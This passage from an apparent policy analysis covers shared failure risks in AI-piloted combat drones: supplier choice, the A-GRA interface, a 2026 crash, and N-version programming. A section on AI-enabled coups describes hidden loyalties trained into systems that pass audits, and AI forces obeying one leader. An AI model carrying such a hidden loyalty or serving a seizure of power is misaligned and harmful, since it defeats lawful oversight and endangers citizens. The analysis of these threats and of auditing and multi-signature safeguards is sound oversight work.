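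Until new software is ready, commanders can keep the drones away from places where the enemy uses the tactic, as Waymo did with roads likely to flood, or have people make the decisions that the learned pilot gets wrong. Either measure could take effect within hours but would mean giving up some missions.

### How fast the two sides adapt in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best public evidence of how long these steps take. Most of that evidence concerns radio links, navigation and engines, often on drones that people steer, so it is a better guide to how fast the contest moves than to how learned pilots fail.

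One method can defeat most drones of a given kind. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* said that jamming suppresses 70% to 95% of radio-controlled drones in his sector. The danger can also appear suddenly. Euromaidan Press reports that a Ukrainian unit flew Chinese-made drones with little interference in late 2022, when one of its small Mavic drones lasted six months. In January 2023, the unit moved to a sector with more jamming and lost the use of three Mavics within two weeks.

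Estimates of the cycle's length range from weeks to months. Nick Reynolds, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, described "maybe a six week learning cycle" in RUSI's *UK firm supports Ukrainian armed forces in drone tech race* (2024). The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA, a US think tank, that adaptation typically takes a few months and sometimes a few weeks. The estimates may differ because some changes take longer than others. Engineers can alter a drone's radio settings much faster than they can design a new interceptor, and the officer in charge of the jamming unit says he can lose the ability to bring down a drone overnight because of a change on the Russian side.

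Detecting a new threat early isn't always enough to stop it. Ukraine had raised its interception rate for propeller-driven Shahed drones to around 90%. Russia then turned to faster jet-powered drones, and the number it launched rose from about 450 in June 2026 to 2,850 in August, according to Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*. Ukrainian specialists had examined a jet-powered drone the year before, but couldn't tell from one aircraft whether Russia would build thousands. Several of the new interceptors that Ukraine tested in July became hard to control at high speed, and some crashed.

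The specialists told The Kyiv Independent that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can make further changes after two or three months. If Russia makes a change every two and a half months and each countermeasure takes five, the defender always has about two changes it can't yet counter. More generally, if an enemy finds a new weakness every I days and the fleet needs F days to close it, the fleet has an open weakness F/I of the time, or all the time if F is larger than I.

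If an enemy found a new weakness every six weeks, the fleet's operator would have to detect each one and release a tested fix within three weeks to keep the fleet free of known weaknesses half the time. Each of the three software fixes that Waymo completed for its recalls took at least eight weeks. An air force at war would have more reason to hurry and might accept shorter testing.

A Ukrainian officer quoted in TechRadar's *Ukrainian UAV expert warns US off-the-shelf drones will fail to survive EW* argues that drones in their standard configuration don't stay effective for long and that every unit should have its own drone laboratory. A unit that changes its own drones can respond to the jamming it faces that week without waiting for a central fix. But its drones then no longer match the rest of the fleet, so the next central update may not work on them, and test results from other units'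 drones are less applicable to them.

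## What have air forces chosen, and how far does it tie them to one supplier?

If an air force discovers a weakness in the software that pilots its drones, it has to wait for the software's maker to fix it, unless another firm's pilot is ready to take over. The US Air Force wants that alternative in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, so it buys the drones and their mission autonomy under separate contracts. For Increment 1, the first group of drones, it has chosen two aircraft makers but plans to settle on one main supplier of mission autonomy.

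The two aircraft, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A, entered production in June 2026 (the prototypes have a Y in front of their names). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 drones by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The exact price is classified, but Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase, put it below a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, or roughly $30 million (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*). The Air Force hasn't disclosed how it will divide the order between the two makers (Military Times).

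Testing continues while the factories start up. In November 2026 a YFQ-42 launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay, according to *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026). Both types were due to take part in an exercise in December.

### From five software firms to one

The number of firms competing to write the drones' pilot software has fallen, risen and fallen again. The last two rows of the table show plans.

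| Date | Firms developing mission autonomy for Increment 1 |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Five, whose names were secret |
| February 2026 | Collins Aerospace and Shield AI |
| June 2026 | Anduril, Collins and Shield AI |
| About December 2026 | One or two of those three |
| Summer 2027 | One primary supplier |

In June 2026 the Air Force also put General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in a pool with the three competitors, and it can buy a licence from any of the six firms over the next six years. Only the three competitors received money for the first six-month round. Helfrich says the Air Force will make a single choice at the end of a second round. On 28 September he said it was "getting close" to narrowing the field, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*, but the Air Force seems not to have announced a decision by early December.

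In February, Helfrich had sounded keener on keeping several vendors. At a public panel transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), he spoke of doing so for as long as possible, "potentially even into large-scale production". The June plan fits that only if "primary" allows for a secondary supplier whose software also flies the aircraft.

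Competition has already produced one more candidate. Anduril learned in mid-2025 that it had lost the previous round, according to Prus in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*. It rebuilt its program, Lattice, with its own money, hired former fighter pilots and improved its simulators. It also worked on explaining why the software acted as it did and making its behaviour feel natural to military pilots. A year later it won a place among the three.

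This is Anduril's own account, but the contract is real, and it shows that a losing firm can come back if the buyer lets it compete again. Anduril could also afford a year without a contract for its pilot and had its own prototype for testing, whereas a small software firm might have had to lay off its engineers.

### How A-GRA separates the pilot from the aircraft

In an Air Force demonstration, a pilot in a crewed fighter enters an order on a tablet, and a data link carries it to the drone's mission autonomy. A-GRA, a government-owned interface, standardizes how the mission autonomy then directs the flight software. A supplier can therefore change the tactics without rewriting the software that keeps the drone in the air.

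A common standard also reduces the number of connections that engineers have to design. With s pilots and a types of aircraft, custom connections would number

s × a

With a common interface, each pilot and each aircraft needs only one connection to the standard, or

s + a

With six pilots, the number falls from 12 to 8 for two aircraft and from 30 to 11 for five. But engineers still need to test all 30 combinations with the standard, because a manoeuvre that suits one aircraft may be too slow or too demanding for another.

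The February 2026 flights covered three of the six possible pairings of three pilots with two aircraft. Collins's program, Sidekick, flew the YFQ-42A, while Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice took turns flying the YFQ-44A during a single flight. No pilot flew both aircraft, although the primary supplier's pilot may eventually have to.

The change in mid-air also took several months of preparation. Engineers from Anduril and Shield AI worked together to connect Hivemind to the YFQ-44A's flight software, with many simulations and tests on the aircraft's hardware, according to Anduril's announcement, reprinted by ASDNews as *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI*. Anduril credits A-GRA with making this work quick. Later suppliers may need less time as the standard matures, but "plug and play" overstates how easy this integration was.

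### A choice of suppliers and a mixture of pilots

The Air Force could have contracts with six suppliers and still fly only one firm's learned pilot. Licences from the other five firms would not prevent the first failure from a flaw that all the copies share. They would help only after that failure, if the Air Force could switch to another pilot in time.

In the previous section's example, detecting an enemy's new tactic and sending out a repair took up to 38 days. Suppose a rival supplier's pilot isn't vulnerable to the tactic but hasn't flown on these drones for a year. If engineers need 90 days to adapt and test it, the original supplier will have finished its repair long before the replacement is ready. An unprepared alternative is still useful if the original supplier raises its prices, goes out of business or can't fix the flaw at all.

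Commanders could, however, switch pilots the same day if every drone already carried a second one that engineers had tested with the current flight software and weapons. The ability to switch this quickly was the most valuable thing about the February flight. To keep it, the Air Force would have to retest the second pilot after every relevant change to the aircraft and have crews practise with that pilot.

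The Air Force could also fly both pilots all the time, say on 300 and 200 drones. If it had to stop using the first, it could keep flying the other 200 drones without switching their software. But drones with different pilots may cooperate less well. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports the company's claim that Hivemind has flown several CCAs in formation and carried out joint tactics for fighting beyond visual range. Copies of one program have an advantage in this kind of teamwork because each can predict what the others will do. A common standard can let Hivemind and Sidekick exchange messages, but it doesn't ensure that they choose the same move.

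### The interface is a shared part too

Every pilot in the programme has to comply with A-GRA, so switching suppliers does not remove a flaw in the standard. The US Navy, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command have agreed with the Air Force on a common baseline that includes autonomy, the reference architecture and the data link, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). The same flaw could therefore affect drones in all four forces.

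Sharing a standard is less risky than sharing a program. If Collins makes a programming error while following the standard, Shield AI's pilot won't have that error. But both would share any omission in the standard. For example, if the interface has no message for the flight software to warn of ice building up on the wings, no supplier's pilot will receive that warning. If suppliers also used the same software to read and write the messages, they would share its bugs.

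The data link is probably the more serious common weakness. An enemy who jams it cuts off the human's orders to every drone in the area, whichever firm wrote the pilot. In the beta-factor model, using several pilots can reduce the share of failures that come from a common cause, but not below the share that comes from the link and the interface. A drone can still be built to carry on with its last order, or fly home, when the link fails. Different suppliers might handle a lost link differently, which would be one benefit of having several.

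Changes to the A-GRA standard need the same care as changes to the pilot. The Air Force requires continuous compliance, so a new version would eventually reach every supplier and every aircraft. A staged release would help if that version contained a mistake.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

The programme's first crash came from the flight software. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot is part of the flight software and separate from the learned, tactical pilot that Collins and Shield AI were developing, so the crash is no evidence that learned pilots are unsafe. Using a different supplier's mission autonomy wouldn't have prevented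 it.

Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports that the company had designed a new autopilot for hard, fighter-like turns. It is of a type known as non-linear inversion, which uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from the motion it wants to the control movement that should produce it. In a much simplified form, if the aircraft's real response to its controls is g and the model's estimate is ĝ, then

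actual motion = (g / ĝ) × wanted motion

Weight and centre of gravity both affect g. If the aircraft responds 30% more strongly than the model predicts, each correction is 30% too large, and the next one has to undo the excess. Public accounts don't give the size of the real error.

General Atomics had flown its standard autopilot for 9.3 million hours on slower drones, but the new one had made about 43 flights. By the rule of three, even 43 flights without a fault would have shown only that crashes were rarer than about one flight in 14. The company's long record was good evidence about a different program doing an easier job, so it couldn't replace tests of the new one.

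All YFQ-42A flights stopped for a little over six weeks, until 21 May, while the company changed the software and the Air Force reviewed the change. Ground tests continued. During the pause, airmen from the unit that is working out how to use the drones repeatedly flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Helfrich credited the "resilient, multi-vendor approach" and said the programme as a whole had continued without interruption.

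He has an interest in saying so, but the flights support his claim. The YFQ-44A could keep flying because both its airframe and its flight software were different. Anduril writes that software in-house, Defense Daily reported in 2025. If the two aircraft had shared an autopilot, both would probably have stopped flying. The same will apply to mission autonomy once there is a primary supplier. If a serious flaw turns up in that supplier's pilot, the Air Force may have to ground both the FQ-42A and the FQ-44A at once, even though different companies built them.

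### Ground the drones or fly with the flaw

Grounding an operational fleet for six weeks takes away part of a country's air power, perhaps when the country needs it most, whereas grounding a prototype delays a test programme. If 150 drones would each have flown one mission a day, a 45-day grounding would cancel 6,750 missions. An enemy who learned of the grounding could attack during those weeks. The alternative is to keep flying with a flaw that has already destroyed at least one aircraft.

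A commander can compare the two by asking whether a mission is worth more than the loss it risks. If V is the value of the mission, q the chance that the flaw destroys the drone and C the drone's cost, it makes sense to fly when

V > q × C

If about one flight in 43 ends in a crash and each aircraft costs $30 million, the expected loss is about $0.7 million per flight. A training flight is hardly worth that much, but a flight that protects a crewed fighter in combat could be worth far more. For drones that carry weapons or fly over towns, C must also include the harm to people on the ground.

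Estimating q is hard. One crash in 43 flights is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about one in 1,700 to one in 8. Right after a crash, engineers may not know whether the software was at fault. The formula also treats the flaw as triggered by chance. If an enemy can trigger it deliberately, q may be close to one for every drone sent to the same battle, and continuing to fly would be the worst choice.

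Between the two extremes, commanders could keep the drones on tasks that don't expose the flaw, go back to an earlier version, or send only as many as they could do without. After the YFQ-42A crash, they might have limited the drones to lighter loads, but only once engineers knew that weight was the problem.

Having two types of drone makes a complete grounding less likely, but doesn't make groundings rarer. Suppose each type is out of action 10% of the time, independently of the other. A fleet of one type then has no drones available 10% of the time. A fleet split evenly between two types has none available 1% of the time and only half available 18% of the time. The average number available is the same for both fleets. If both types also depend on one mission pilot that is out of action 5% of the time, the split fleet has no drones available about 6% of the time, which cancels more than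 half of the benefit of the second airframe.

### Programmes outside the United States

Sweden has tested an AI pilot on a crewed fighter, the Gripen E. The program, Centaur, comes from the German defence company Helsing. Over three flights in May and June 2025, it flew the aircraft through practice fights beyond visual range and advised the human pilot on board when to fire. In the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab, which makes the Gripen, keeps flight-critical software separate from tactical software, so its engineers could add Centaur without rebuilding the flight controls.

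The separation is technically similar to the American one, but Saab designed the boundary. A competitor to Helsing would presumably need Saab's cooperation to install its own program on the aircraft, whereas the US government owns A-GRA and can give it to any firm it likes. But a small air force with one main type of fighter gains less from a standard that covers many aircraft. Three test flights also don't commit Sweden to Centaur, and a human pilot can take over, a backup that a CCA lacks.

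Other countries may adopt the American standard, A-GRA. In *What's Next For CCAs After U.S. Air Force Downselect?*, two of Wall's colleagues compare it to a mobile phone's operating system and expect it to help allies such as Australia and Japan work with American drones. Just as phones with the same operating system can run different apps, an ally could use A-GRA with a pilot from its own industry. It could also buy the pilot that the US Air Force has already tested, which would be cheaper but would put the same flaws in several countries' fleets.

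### What a second supplier costs

A second pilot costs money even if it never flies in combat. Its supplier has to keep up with new weapons and new versions of the standard, and the Air Force has to test it on each aircraft. Those costs don't depend much on the number of drones, while the savings from competition do. If F is the yearly cost of keeping a second supplier, N the number of drones, P the yearly licence fee for each, and s the fraction by which competition lowers the fee, the second supplier pays for itself when

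N × P × s > F

The real fees aren't public. With an invented fee of $1 million per drone per year, a 10% discount from competition and a cost of $80 million a year to keep a second supplier, the second supplier would pay for itself in a fleet of more than 800 drones. It would lose money in a fleet of 150, though the protection against a grounding or an enemy's trick might be worth the difference. The planned growth to 1,000 drones therefore strengthens the case for a second supplier.

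The F-35 relies on a single engine design because the Pentagon cancelled a second one in 2011, when finishing it would have cost nearly $3 billion more. In 2014 an engine caught fire during take-off, and the United States grounded all its F-35s for almost two weeks. A second engine would have kept some of them flying. Two weeks of grounding in peacetime probably did less than $3 billion of damage, so the cancellation may still have been the right decision, but it would look worse if the fire had happened during a war.

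Training is a reason to use a single AI pilot. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, whose unit flies the drones, said at the February panel that managing them while flying a fighter is already mentally demanding, and that the different programs and aircraft are "not equal". A fighter pilot who works with two kinds of AI pilot has to remember how each responds to the same order. The common tablet display makes this easier, but it can't make the AI pilots' tactics alike. A second type seems to be less of a burden on the ground. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* quotes a speaker named Gavin as saying that maintainers and operators learned their jobs within a week.

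Splitting the fleet between suppliers also gives each one less data to learn from. The phone-packing robots learned better in larger fleets, so two suppliers that each learn from half of the drones could both end up with a worse pilot than one supplier with all the data. The Air Force could avoid this by giving every supplier the records from every drone, but it would have to own the records, and all the drones would have to keep them in the same format. Its June announcement covers licences and fees but not who owns the flight data.

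A supplier is hard to replace if only it holds the data, even when the interface is open. It is also harder to replace once crews are used to its tools. Anduril has built its own tools for planning missions, monitoring drones in flight and reviewing their decisions afterwards, and a squadron that changed to another firm's pilot might have to learn new ones. Jensen's unit already works with the software suppliers almost daily, and the better that relationship works, the more the Air Force would lose by ending it. Jensen hopes crews will one day report a problem after a flight and find a fix installed the next morning, though he admits this may be "a little ways off".

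If Anduril wins in 2027, it will supply the FQ-44A's airframe, flight software and tactical pilot, as well as the tactical pilot for General Atomics' competing aircraft. General Atomics would then have to share technical details with its rival to keep its own drone up to date. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes A-GRA as a protection against "vendor lock", and the standard does let the Air Force replace Anduril's pilot without replacing the aircraft. But it can't guarantee that anyone else will have maintained a comparable pilot.

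The contract gives the Air Force some leverage over whichever firm wins. The Air Force pays the full licence fee only if the software provides what its crews need, judged partly by their feedback and by performance in combat. This leverage is weaker if no competitor is ready to take over, because the supplier can accept a lower fee for a while, knowing that the Air Force can't stop using the software without grounding the drones.

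The Air Force could keep the runner-up ready by having its pilot fly a small part of the fleet, perhaps 50 drones out of 500. The runner-up would then keep its engineers and have recent flights on the current aircraft, and some crews would already know how to work with its pilot, so changing suppliers might take days or weeks instead of months. Those 50 drones would still be too few to replace the other 450 in a war.

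## Who controls a force whose aircraft all run the same software?

A shared pilot can be dangerous even when it works as its makers intended, because whoever controls its training, orders or updates may decide what every aircraft does. Having a second supplier helps an air force less when the wrong person controls working software than when the software fails.

### Refusal as a check

A leader who wants to use an air force illegally needs pilots, mechanics and officers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

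Suppose a plot needs at least 80 of an air force's 100 aircraft, and each crew independently has a 70% chance of obeying the plotters. On average 70 crews will obey, and the chance that at least 80 will is only about 2%. If copies of one controller fly all 100 aircraft, they all obey or all refuse. A 70% chance of making the controller obey therefore gives the plotters a 70% chance of getting the aircraft they need, even though the average number that obey is still 70.

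Copying sometimes works against the plotters. If each crew had a 90% chance of obeying, plotters would get the 80 aircraft they needed from the human force more than 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the shared controller. Individual refusal is therefore a strong check only when many people would refuse. Real crews also influence one another, and plotters pick the units they expect to be loyal, so the human force is probably less safe than the 2% figure suggests.

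Soldiers' disobedience can be a danger as well as a protection, since coups often begin when soldiers turn on an elected government. A controller that always follows orders would remove that threat, as long as the people who control it have the lawful authority to do so.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, argue that AI more capable than people could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

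- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader alone, and so no longer needs human support.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone in charge of an AI project trains systems that pass security tests but later act for that person. The report's example is military robots that carry out a coup after the armed forces have deployed them.
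- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan, persuade and break into computers until they are strong enough to take over.

Hidden loyalty is the risk that depends most on copying. It resembles a shared flaw planted on purpose, and someone who plants it in one training run puts it in every aircraft. If four suppliers had trained four controllers separately, that person would have to corrupt several of them or find something they all use, such as a common underlying model.

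A force can be loyal to one leader even if its aircraft run different software. Four different controllers would be as useful to a president as one if each obeyed the president without question. A single controller only makes the arrangement quicker to set up, because one update can change whom the whole force obeys. Exclusive access has even less to do with the aircraft's software, because it depends on how far ahead one group's AI is, though that group would benefit from running thousands of copies of its best system as planners or hackers.

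### What is evidence and what is conjecture

There seems to be no public record of anyone attempting a coup with AI-controlled aircraft. The full argument also assumes AI that can replace people across most military work, which the software that flies today's drones can't do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies use their own systems internally, also concludes that an AI-enabled coup would need few human conspirators, but this restates the argument rather than supporting it with observations.

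The idea of a hidden loyalty has some support. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that behavioural tests mostly missed a hidden loyalty in small language models, but a check of the training data caught it. It is still uncertain whether anyone could hide one in a flight controller and keep it working through years of retraining.

A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. If the software had aims its makers hadn't intended, the plotters might end up giving it control of the country. This risk could deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one's attempt would be no safer for everyone else.

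### A supplier and a government disagree

In 2026 the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic went to court over who decides what military AI will refuse to do. The software was Claude, a family of language models, not an aircraft controller. According to Anthropic's petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and six months later insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

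In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered a policy that would make all vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic kept its two limits, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

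Anthropic argues that AI models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates people's rights. The Pentagon says private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers added that the restrictions could disable military systems during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

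In August a federal judge in California found the designation "illegal and baseless", but in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorized under its contract (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

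Both sides have a point. A supplier's limit applies to every copy at once, so it could stop a government from misusing a whole fleet. But it also gives a company's managers, whom voters didn't choose and can't remove, a veto over part of the country's defence. If the government can strike out any limit it dislikes, the only remaining protections are the law and officials' willingness to follow it. The dispute was over limits that both sides knew about, so it is evidence of a struggle over control, not of a hidden loyalty.

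In an earlier ruling, the California judge said that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude". But stopping was not that easy. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. Stopping would be even harder for an air force whose drones all ran one firm's piloting software.

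### Three replies, and a force with fewer people

A government can use central control to enforce the law as well as to break it. If it decides that no drone may release a weapon within a kilometre of a hospital, one update can apply the rule to every aircraft. The fleet can then follow the rule more consistently than any human force has, because there is no tired or vengeful crew to ignore it.

Whoever can add a rule to the shared software can usually remove it, and in a force with no crews there may be nobody in a position to notice. Written limits can be easy to lift. In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including bans on particular uses, as long as the exception is legal (MeriTalk, *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). A controller also can't determine which of two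 rival governments is lawful, even if it can use a map to identify a hospital.

Aircraft without pilots still need people to fuel them, load their weapons and run their bases and radio links. Suppose a mission needs m people on the ground and any one of them can stop it. If each independently has a chance q of refusing, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)ᵐ

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing to take part (q), and one refusal stops the mission, a mission that needs 50 people goes ahead about 8% of the time. If automation cuts the 50 people to ten, it goes ahead about 60% of the time. A mechanic may not know what the target is, so q could be much lower for ground crew than for pilots.

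This reply is sound for now, but the US Army already plans to rely less on people for some of this work. It wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous weapons, combat vehicles and resupply boats by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A deadline in a memorandum does not guarantee a working autonomous supply chain, and if that supply chain still needs human mechanics, they would preserve part of the check.

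People can also refuse to fire. A human decides whether current US drone wingmen release a weapon, so a plotter would need the cooperation of whoever holds that authority. The strength of this check depends on how many people hold it. If each person supervises two drones, a plotter would need 50 willing people to use 100 drones, but only five if each supervises 20.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 could change too. It allows for human judgment over the use of force, but an official said the 2023 version "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive (Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if the new version reduced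 commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). No revised directive seems to have been published by early December.

### More than one signature on an update

Requiring several organisations to sign each update helps protect against outside attackers and can also stop a single insider from changing the whole fleet. The signers might be the air force, an independent test agency and a body that answers to the legislature.

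Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of approving a harmful update, through error or pressure, and a 90% chance of being ready to approve an urgent repair within a day. If the signers act independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Signatures required | Harmful update approved | Urgent repair approved within a day |
|---|---|---|
| One signer only | 5% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97% |
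| All three | 0.01% | 73% |

Requiring any two of three signers does better in both columns than requiring a single signer. Requiring all three gives much more protection but would delay more than a quarter of urgent repairs, and the previous sections showed how harmful a delay can be when an enemy has found a weakness. The figures no longer hold if all three signers answer to the same minister, since one instruction could then produce all three signatures. Signatures also do not protect against a commander who gives an unlawful order to unaltered software.

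### Auditing the training

Tests of the finished controller may not reveal a hidden loyalty, so auditors also need the training data, the instructions that engineers used to score the controller's choices, and a record of who changed either. They should be able to retrain the controller from those records and compare the result with the version on the aircraft. This would take time and computing power, and each auditor would be another person who could leak the software to an enemy.

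A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 covers a small part of this problem. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it requires teams that use AI to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and it requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These rules mainly address careless code, and an insider with authority to approve changes could follow them and still plant a hidden loyalty in the software.

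The Pentagon is also short of people to do the checking, and an audit that nobody carries out wouldn't stop a plotter. The office that promotes its guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which describes a review by Congress's watchdog. Officials on three of the ten AI projects in the review didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the software after deployment. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300.

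Using separate suppliers would make a hidden loyalty harder to spread and would let auditors compare one supplier's software with another's. But a government could also more easily replace a firm that refused an unlawful request, so the refusal would do less to stop it.

### Logs that a legislature can read

Liang reports that a defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would require autonomous weapons to record their target-selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also require that operators be able to intervene and take manual control. The House version is sparser and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congressional staff were still negotiating in mid-November, and both bills expire if Congress doesn't enact a final version before 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

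Logs are more useful before a coup than during one, because they can't stop a coup that is over in a day. Beforehand, they might reveal an unexplained update or a rehearsal, and officers who expect an inquiry may be less willing to take part. To use logs this way, legislators need to get them without asking the people they are investigating. In November, President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and work with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If the same applied to drone logs, a president under suspicion would know what Congress had asked for. Automatically sending a copy to a secure office in the legislature would avoid this, but it would also give spies another place to look for the logs.

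### Loyalty to an office

Anyone writing a rule against loyalty to an individual must also specify whom the controller should obey. They could tie the authority to give orders to an office. The defence secretary's digital key would then stop working when the secretary left office, and no version of the software could name a person whose orders override everyone else's. Auditors could check part of this by giving the controller the same order from different office-holders and comparing its behaviour.

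The provisions that Liang describes require compliance with the law of armed conflict and with Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. None of them addresses loyalty to one person or who must approve an update.

Such a rule is hardest to apply when people disagree about who holds the office, as when two people each claim to be commander-in-chief after a disputed election. If the drones obeyed whoever held the keys, the outgoing side would have a great advantage. If they refused both, the country couldn't use its drones until a court ruled, and a foreign enemy might attack before then. A human force would face the same choice, but its members could hesitate, talk to one another or take different sides. A fleet with one controller would do whatever its programmers had decided years before.

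## Would several different pilots be safer?

A fleet that runs several different pilots is less exposed to the flaws of any one of them, as long as the pilots don't all make the same mistakes. Software engineers once hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this on a simple anti-missile program in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

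Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the program from one specification without discussing it with one another. Each version had to read simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Once a version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. They counted a case as a failure if any of the version's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

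Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. For example, two programs from different universities failed 2,297 and 936 times. They shared 325 failures, when about two would be expected by chance.

One common mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point the program starts from, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

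### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) argued in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separately developed programs can fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Similarly, two students who never copy from each other can both get the hardest exam question wrong.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a separately written program fails on input x. Two such programs both fail on that input with a chance of θ(x)². If p is the average of θ over all inputs, the chance that both fail on a random input is

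p² + variance of θ

Independence predicts only p². The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose all programs handle the same 99% of inputs correctly, and each has a 10% chance of failing on each of the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), a hundred times as often. The correlation between their failures is about 0.1, although neither programmer influenced the other.

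Later work by Littlewood and Miller allowed for programs built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, writes this general case as

p₁ × p₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. If they have trouble with different inputs, it is negative, and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. A fleet operator should therefore look for pilots with different weaknesses, such as one that relies mainly on cameras and another mainly on radar.

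### Replies to the experiment

Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several separately written programs run side by side and the majority answer wins. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, objected that the students' work was casual and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence. A NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities tested for it and again found that the programs didn't fail independently.

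Knight and Leveson never claimed that extra versions were useless. In their experiment, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 18. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have cut it to about 0.000001, a factor of more than 600. They also pointed out that hardly anyone had checked whether spending the same money on testing would have achieved more.

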